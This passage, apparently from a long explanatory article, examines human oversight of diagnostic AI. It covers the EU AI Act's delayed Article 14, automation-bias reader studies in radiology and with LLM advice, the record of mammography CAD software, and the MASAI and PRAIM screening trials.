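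Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act was due to take full effect by August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where existing product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
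| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 begins to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, including older ones |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell manufacturers how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

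Many products will be exempt from Article 14 even after August 2028. The European Parliament and Council exempted systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells one copy of its software before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

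The Commission could also narrow Article 14 before it takes effect, for products whose own legislation gives equal or better protection. The Medical Device Regulation has general rules on usability and user error but no article on human oversight of AI, so the Commission would have to explain why those rules give equivalent protection.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act no longer applies directly. If lawmakers moved medical devices there too, manufacturers would no longer have to follow Article 14, on human oversight, unless the medical device rules included a similar requirement.

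Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the Digital Omnibus, but because she thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the changes are mostly cosmetic and give the EU more time without fixing the problem. Manufacturers will still face most of the same duties eventually, but until then they can sell diagnostic software in Europe without meeting the Act's standard for human oversight.

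### Two legal critiques of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) studied such policies and objected that people are often unable to do the job the policies give them. Green also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person checking it. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's description of this as "a loophole".

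When a radiologist using the software misses a tumour, reviewers tend to ask about the radiologist and not the software. The company that makes the software may then have little reason to find out how often it misleads people.

Wilson and colleagues add that a company can gain a legal advantage by including a human. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so they may not apply if a person is added to the process. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when a company or commentator uses a phrase such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what the human achieves.

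Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify that choice and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human who is strong where an algorithm is weak and expect to get the best of both, because the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone.

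The worked example contains two such failures. The clinician dismisses 4.5 cancers that the software had found. She also accepts the software's all-clear for some cancers that she would have found by herself. If their errors are independent, she would find 8.5 of the software's 10 misses when working alone, but she finds only four after seeing its all-clear.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide what the human is for and then regulate the human and machine as one system. A radiologist who signs a computer-drafted report might be there to correct it, to take legal responsibility or to reassure the patient. A hospital that mainly wants a signature could give her 30 seconds per scan, which would be far too little time if her job is to find what the draft left out.

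### Replies to the critiques

The best defense of medical regulators is that they already do some of what these critics ask. Green was writing about government agencies that often adopt algorithms without testing how officials use them. By contrast, the FDA usually expects the maker of a CADe or CADx product to test clinicians and software together before sale, and few other fields require anything like this. The evidence is still incomplete, because a product can pass even if readers catch few of its errors, and triage software usually reaches the market without a reader study.

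Another reply is that well-designed oversight can work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three forms, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, so that together they can outperform either alone. The clinician in the worked example detects some errors but does not achieve synergy.

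Gaube and colleagues also suggest giving some of the oversight to people other than the person reading the scan. In their example, a radiologist uses software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a decline in the software's accuracy. The patient's safety then depends less on whether one busy person stays alert. An audit may come too late to help a patient with a brain bleed, but it could help later patients.

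Gaube and colleagues concede to Green that oversight can easily fail, that it may sometimes be impossible, and that a poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Their framework describes what a hospital should set up, but the hospital would still have to measure whether the setup works.

A more practical objection to the critics is that demanding more evidence also harms patients. In the worked example, clinicians miss 4.5 fewer cancers per 100 when they use the software, so those cancers go undetected during each year of delay. This is a serious argument against requiring a long trial for every assistive product. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a standalone test, because a company can usually run one on the same cases it collects for its reader study.

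## Do readers catch the software's mistakes?

The first premise of the argument for human oversight is that clinicians notice enough of the software's errors. In the worked example above, the clinician accepted the software's all-clear for a hypothetical 60% of the cancers it missed. Investigators can measure the actual rate by showing clinicians wrong outputs and counting how often they accept them.

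Many investigators decide in advance what the "software" will report for each case and make some of the reports wrong. Others use a real model, whose mistakes are more like the ones clinicians will see at work.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

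| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always saw the software's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated wrongly anyway. Even if those mammograms were harder, that seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Rating a mammogram 1 instead of 2 makes no difference to the woman, but rating it 4 instead of 2 may lead to a biopsy.

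### Wrong all-clears and wrong alarms

A clinician can wrongly accept a false alarm or a false all-clear from the software. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured these errors separately and compared both with unaided reading.

Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, an experimenter gave the radiologists made-up results that supposedly came from new AI programs. These were wrong for 12 X-rays, with four cancers labelled "normal" and eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist, who had guessed that the study might be about his or her own behaviour.

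The three AI sessions differed in how the investigators presented the AI's results. They told the radiologists either that the result would stay in the patient's file or that it would not be saved. In the last session, they also drew a box around any suspicious area.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI wrongly raised the alarm |
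|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result saved | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Both kinds of error misled the radiologists. The figures for missed cancers rest on only 20 readings per session (five radiologists each reading four X-rays), so the true rate could be well above or below 33%. The eight healthy patients' X-rays must have looked suspicious, since the radiologists sent about half of them for CT without prompting. When the AI was right, the radiologists did better with it than without it.

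Bernstein and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, who gave mammograms to two separate groups of readers. Readers without the detection software recognised 46% of the cancers that the software had missed, while readers with it recognised only 21%.

In breast screening, a wrong all-clear matters more than a wrong alarm. If a radiologist accepts a wrong alarm, the woman has an anxious few weeks and perhaps a biopsy, but the extra tests usually reveal the mistake. If the radiologist accepts a wrong all-clear, nobody looks again until the next screening or until the woman finds a lump. But wrong alarms are much more common. Where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises about 165 wrong alarms for every wrong all-clear.

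A wrong all-clear is also probably harder to catch, because it leaves the radiologist no mark to inspect.

A French experiment on double reading fits this pattern. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. The second reader saw boxes that the first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The investigators randomly decided whether the first reader was a radiologist or a commercial AI product, and whether the second reader knew which.

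The second readers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). These totals cover both kinds of first reader, with each breast counted separately. The second readers rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses.

The second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague, contrary to the usual worry about automation bias. This is the best evidence here that radiologists can be properly sceptical of software. But the extra corrections were mainly of false alarms, so the result is less reassuring about the cancers that the AI missed. The readers also had good reason to be sceptical, because the investigators had told them how accurate the AI was, and it raised more false alarms than the human first readers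 did. They were sometimes too sceptical and dismissed cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

### The software's own mistakes on knee scans

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital used a real AI model and planted no errors. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury, on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan both with and without the AI, in random order and 14 days apart. The clinicians also had each patient's history and examination results. Beforehand, the researchers explained how accurate the model was and showed them examples of its mistakes.

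The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 aided readings, it corrected 833 mistakes that clinicians had made alone. In another 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong answer. These errors made up 45.5% of the 290 that clinicians made with the AI, and the researchers attributed them to automation bias.

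That percentage sounds alarming, but it is high partly because the AI had eliminated most other errors. The researchers' counts also allow a more direct measure of oversight:

| | Share of readings | Clinicians right without the AI | Clinicians right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, it lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 10 points, but they still reached the right diagnosis two thirds of the time. The 132 misled readings probably overstate the AI's influence. In about 64 other readings, clinicians changed from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, and some of the changes in both directions must be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same scan. The net loss was about 68 readings, or nearly a quarter of the errors made with the AI.

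The clinicians did not notice the effect. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore can't find out how well its oversight works by asking its staff.

### Wrong answers from language models

A language model can state and explain a diagnosis in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, raises the plausible but untested concern that such prose conveys more confidence than is justified.

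*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the investigators had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

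Physicians given unaltered advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. The group given flawed advice also scored 14 points lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both comparisons average over all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If scores fell only on the other three, the drop on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some physicians might have made the same mistakes on their own.

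Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran a larger experiment for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) and left the model's own errors in the advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

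| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

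The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw a list of five options followed the first one far too often when that option was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options can look complete and so discourage doctors from thinking of others.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Their results support this only in comparison with the list, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Step-by-step advice may have helped mainly because it was right more often and radiologists were more willing to follow it when it was right. Its benefit was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but it persisted in an analysis that adjusted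 for the model's accuracy.

Both models are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean doctors will find the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### Experience and differences between individuals

In several of these experiments, less experienced clinicians were easier to mislead. The 11 inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. They were significantly more likely than the two more experienced groups to follow a suggested category that was too high. But even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong category more often than the right one when the suggested category was wrong.

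The experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, half of them with false alarms from the AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group had only three radiologists. The AI's errors were all false alarms, so the study doesn't show whether experts would catch an aneurysm the AI missed.

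Inexperienced clinicians also have the most to gain. In the Peking experiment, the AI misled each general orthopaedic doctor 4.5 times on average and each sports medicine expert 1.6 times. But it corrected 36 mistakes per general doctor and only about four per expert. A hospital that let only its experts use the software would avoid some errors but lose most of the benefit.

These group averages may not help a hospital decide which of its radiologists should use a product. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance would affect a radiologist. This is compatible with the smaller experiments, because the study measured the overall effect of assistance,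 which includes correct outputs as well as wrong ones. A senior radiologist might be misled less by wrong outputs but also benefit less from correct ones. The finding does suggest that a hospital would have to test its radiologists individually instead of relying on their CVs.

### Which remedies work

Researchers have suggested many ways to reduce automation bias but have tested few of them on clinicians. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that they mostly presented remedies as recommendations or design principles, without evaluating whether they worked. No experiment described here shows that a remedy makes clinicians reliably catch cases the software wrongly clears, though a few small changes have shown some benefit.

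**Recording one's own reading first.** A radiologist who commits to an answer before seeing the software's at least has to search the image herself, though she may still defer to the software afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) describes residents (trainee radiologists) who rated mammograms and then reconsidered with AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

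Reluctance to change a recorded reading protects a radiologist from the software's mistakes, but it could also stop her from accepting its corrections. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic decision support in which advice improved accuracy if doctors received it before forming a hypothesis but did little if it came later. None of the experiments above directly compared wrong outputs shown before and after a recorded reading, though this would be fairly easy to test.

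**Showing confidence.** Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that software could display the probability of each output. The Peking researchers had displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage and a coloured bar, and had warned clinicians not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. But misleading events were most concentrated among scans where the AI showed a confidence of just 25%. Every aided clinician saw the confidence display, so errors might have been more common without it, but it didn't prevent enough of them.

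The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help readers catch the software's mistakes. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and by about 9 when it also explained its predictions.

Results looked more promising with the box in Bernstein's experiment, where missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. But the X-rays showing these cancers had no boxes, because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues think boxes on other X-rays may have saved the radiologists effort that they could spend searching the unmarked ones. A simpler possible explanation is that the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time.

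Readers may catch more mistakes if they know that advice comes from a machine and how often the machine is wrong. In Sossavi's experiment, second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether that reader was a radiologist or the AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The investigators assigned this knowledge at random, so this is some of the better evidence for any remedy. But they gave all the second readers the AI's accuracy figures, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of those figures.

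The physicians in the Pakistani trial had spent part of their 20-hour course learning to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed advice still misled them. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless, only that a hospital can't assume it protects staff from bad advice.

**Keeping the software's result out of the patient's file.** In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists accepted slightly fewer wrong alarms when they believed nobody would save the AI's result (80.5% against 86.0%). They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI when a lawyer could later find a record that they disagreed. Not saving the results would hinder surveillance, which depends on stored outputs. A hospital could perhaps keep them in a separate quality-control database,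 but that might not reassure a radiologist worried about being sued.

**Withholding doubtful outputs.** The Peking researchers estimated what would have happened if the AI's output had been withheld on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead readers. Misleading events would have fallen by 42% and corrections by only 3%, but total errors would have fallen by 9%, from 290 to 265. The researchers used the same data to choose which outputs to withhold and to estimate the benefit, so the real gain might be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, found that withholding helps when the human is more accurate than the AI but can be worse than showing everything when the AI is more accurate.

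### Are planted errors too common to be realistic?

One objection to these experiments is that the software is wrong far more often than a real product would be. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases included flawed advice.

For false alarms, the objection is weaker than it sounds. The mammogram software described above would be wrong about 10% of the time, almost always by raising a false alarm. Bernstein's simulated AI was wrong on about 13% of X-rays, which is not much worse.

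The objection is much stronger for wrong all-clears. Bernstein's radiologists encountered four of them in 90 X-rays, while a radiologist using the software above would encounter one in about 1,700 mammograms. An experiment with so many wrong all-clears greatly exaggerates how many patients they harm. But it doesn't necessarily exaggerate how often radiologists believe a wrong all-clear when they get one, and may even understate it. People who keep seeing software fail have a reason to be on guard, as Sossavi's second readers were, while a radiologist who has read a thousand mammograms without encountering a wrong all-clear has little reason to expect one in the next.

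A better objection is that planted errors may be easier to spot than the software's real ones. Bernstein's radiologists missed the four cancers only 2.7% of the time when they read alone, so these were tumours that a radiologist would normally see. Real software probably misses subtler tumours. In Alberdi's experiment, unaided readers recognised fewer than half of the cancers that the software had missed. A wrong all-clear can't cause a missed diagnosis if the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway, so planting errors on visible tumours makes automation bias look more harmful than it is.

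This may be one reason the AI's mistakes reduced the Peking clinicians' accuracy by only 10 points. However, those clinicians had two advantages over someone screening mammograms. They were looking for a single common injury, and they had the results of a physical examination.

The clinician in the earlier example would miss 15 cancers in 100 alone, and 10.5 with the software if she accepted 60% of its misses. If she accepted only a third, as Bernstein's radiologists did when results were saved and no box was shown, the pair would miss about 8. But a third is a rough estimate from five radiologists and four X-rays. Investigators would need about 170,000 mammograms to observe 100 wrong all-clears at their natural rate.

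## Do gains in reader studies appear in the clinic?

The second premise of the argument for human oversight is that performance in studies carries over to practice. The longest test of this premise has been in mammography. American radiologists have used detection software on mammograms since 1998, and investigators have compared more than half a million mammograms read with it to others read without it.

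### The first approval, in 1998

On 26 June 1998 the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000. Mammograms were still on film, so the machine scanned each film with a laser, searched the digital copy for signs of cancer and displayed marks on a monitor where it found them. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, radiologists were to finish their own reading first, then check the marked areas for anything they had overlooked.

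In announcing its approval of ImageChecker, the FDA (1998) estimated that radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers. About half of the other 20 had cancerous features that the radiologist had overlooked, while the rest looked benign. With ImageChecker, it said, radiologists would find almost 88. The FDA based the approval on the manufacturer's studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the advice of its radiology panel. The announcement gave no figure for false alarms.

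Constance Lehman and colleagues, whose own study appears below, later described the early evidence for CAD as laboratory work that measured how well the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. A figure close to 88 would result if the software marked eight of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acted on all eight marks, but the second assumption is doubtful.

The evidence for a rival product had a similar gap, because its benefit was estimated from the software's marks and its effect on recalls from radiologists' decisions. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* summarises the studies behind this CAD system, which the FDA approved in January 2002. On earlier mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, the software marked lesions worth investigating in 23% of cases, on average 14 months before the diagnosis. In a separate study, ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of women when they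 used the software and 15.1% when they didn't.

### How payment spread the software

ImageChecker cost $179,500 at launch, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), and few clinics bought it at first. In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. By then Congress had required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare raised the payment. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

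In 2007 Medicare paid about $20 extra for a mammogram read with CAD, so a clinic could recover the software's launch price after about 9,000 mammograms. The extra payment didn't depend on whether the software found any cancers. MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* reported that Joshua Fenton and colleagues, who carried out the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, attributed its rapid spread partly to FDA approval and insurers' payments.

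### What Fenton and Lehman found

Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. They used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker during the study period, so the researchers could compare those facilities before and after the change.

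Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when digital images were replacing film. They compared digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
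| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

Fenton's study was too small to prove that CAD found no more cancers, though it is often cited as proof. Only 156 women developed cancer at the seven facilities after the switch, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 77% to 89%, which includes the 88% in the FDA's announcement. The study clearly shows that false alarms rose. Biopsies also rose by a fifth, and Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it found. The facilities had chosen to adopt CAD, so something else might have changed at the same time, but their patients and radiologists were much the same before and after.

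Fenton later led a study of 1.6 million mammograms in seven states. Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that specificity was again lower with CAD and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same.

Lehman's study is more relevant to the promised benefit. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds that a radiologist would catch a cancer were 0.81 times as high with CAD as without it (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). Even the top of that interval corresponds to a gain in sensitivity of about one percentage point, compared with the eight points the FDA had announced. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the result, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain it.

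Most worryingly, among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues warn that this was a subgroup analysis and that radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. The comparison is weak evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers, but it gives no sign that CAD helped them.

### Why practice differed from the early studies

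Early CAD programs put two to four marks on the average woman's mammograms. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues considered, CAD would help detect one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To benefit from that one mark, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 others.

The software's marks are correct far more often in a test set with extra cancers. An Italian experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, used 120 cases, 31 of them cancers that screening had missed. The software made 340 marks, and about one in 20 was on a cancer.

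The many false marks in practice may also explain why CAD increased false alarms in Fenton's study but not in Lehman's later one. Radiologists who were new to CAD seem to have acted on too many marks. Those who had used it for years may have learned to dismiss nearly all of them, which would remove both the harm and the benefit. Better software and digital images could also have reduced the false alarms, and neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

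Computer-aided detection can lower a radiologist's sensitivity if she searches less carefully because she expects the software to help, but not if she completes her own reading first and then only adds findings. In a reader study described by the trade magazine Patient Care, radiologists working alone found 37.4% of the cancers that the software didn't mark. When they could see its marks on other areas, they found 30.1%. Their sensitivity for marked cancers barely changed (82.7% alone and 83.1% with the software), and overall sensitivity went from 63.2% to 62%.

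The CAD programs of that period were better at finding calcifications, which are tiny bright specks of calcium, than soft masses. In the Italian experiment, the software marked both clusters of calcifications at cancer sites but only 16 of 41 masses. Calcifications are often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are confined to a milk duct and may never spread. Lehman and colleagues found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without it, but no increase in invasive cancers, which are the ones that kill. The benefit of finding the extra cancers was therefore uncertain.

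### Whether reader studies were to blame

Some reader studies of CAD matched its results in practice, so this history doesn't show that reader studies can't be trusted. The reader study in Patient Care found no overall gain from CAD, as Lehman and colleagues did in clinical practice. They also cite a large reader study of digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. The least accurate prediction was the one in the 1998 announcement.

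In the Italian experiment, CAD raised the sensitivity of 19 radiologists from 32.2% to 42.1%. But they recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%, so they may mostly have become more willing to call any mammogram suspicious. Anyone who looked at both increases would have expected roughly what Fenton later saw at the seven facilities.

A randomised trial in England was more favourable to the old software. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers. The trial enrolled 31,057 women, and most of the mammograms were read both ways, so it largely compared two readings of the same images. Both procedures detected virtually the same proportion of cancers, so one reader with CAD could apparently match two readers in England at a time when American radiologists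 were gaining little from similar software.

The two results are compatible because the English trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD. If a second reader added little at those centres, one reader with useless software would have detected almost as many cancers as two readers. The trial showed that the centres could replace the second reader with CAD without missing many more cancers, but not how much the software contributed to that result.

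The history of CAD is therefore strong evidence against approving assistive software by testing only its marks and assuming how radiologists will respond to them. It is weaker evidence against a careful modern reader study, which measures that response. Such a study still can't reproduce the rarity of cancer or months of use, and radiologists behave differently in a laboratory. Accounting for these factors requires testing the software in a working clinic.

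### What the software did in the MASAI trial

The best evidence of this kind comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with Transpara, an AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., January 2026) reports the final results.

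Transpara did two jobs in the trial:

1. It scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Women with scores from 1 to 9 had one radiologist and women with a score of 10 had two, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains.
2. It highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

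The highlighting resembles what ImageChecker did. The scoring is different because it determined how many people read a woman's mammograms, without a clinician reviewing that number first. If a cancer scored 4, the woman had one reader instead of two. A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whom to recall.

The scoring also accounts for most of the time saved. If a tenth of women score 10, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction that is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

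It may also have helped the radiologists find cancers. Suppose that 8 in 1,000 women have cancer and that 80% of those with cancer score 10. Then about one in 16 women who score 10 has cancer, compared with one in 560 among the rest. A radiologist who knows that a woman scored 10 has good reason to search her images carefully, whereas the old CAD programs put marks on nearly everyone's images.

### What MASAI found

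The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew quickly afterward. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so a reduction in them is better evidence of benefit than an increase in the number of cancers detected at screening.

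| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial in the second row was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new procedure was worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and it found that the new procedure wasn't. Many news reports presented the result as a 12% cut in interval cancers, which the trial doesn't establish. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reported the result correctly.

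The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031, epocrates reports). But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would rise even if every additional cancer were harmless. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The software may have helped radiologists find the rest years before they would have caused symptoms, or some may never have caused any. Later screening rounds can help settle this, since cancers that radiologists have already found can't turn up again.

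At least part of the gain appears to have been real. AusDoc reports that the AI group's interval cancers included 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer cancers that were not "luminal A", usually the slowest-growing type. These percentages are rough because they come from subsets of an already small number of cancers. The trial wasn't designed to measure deaths.

This is a good result, even interpreted cautiously. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with no increase in false alarms and no sign that they missed more dangerous disease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the investigators' view that the findings could justify using AI in screening, particularly where radiologists are scarce. That seems right for a Swedish programme considering the same product and procedure.

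When MASAI's results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The older English trial had tested CAD that predated deep learning.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) was larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered about 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites and used software from the Berlin company Vara. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms in both groups, so the software didn't replace a reader.

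The software also labelled mammograms as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. Its "safety net" alerted a radiologist if she judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and she could change her decision or keep it.

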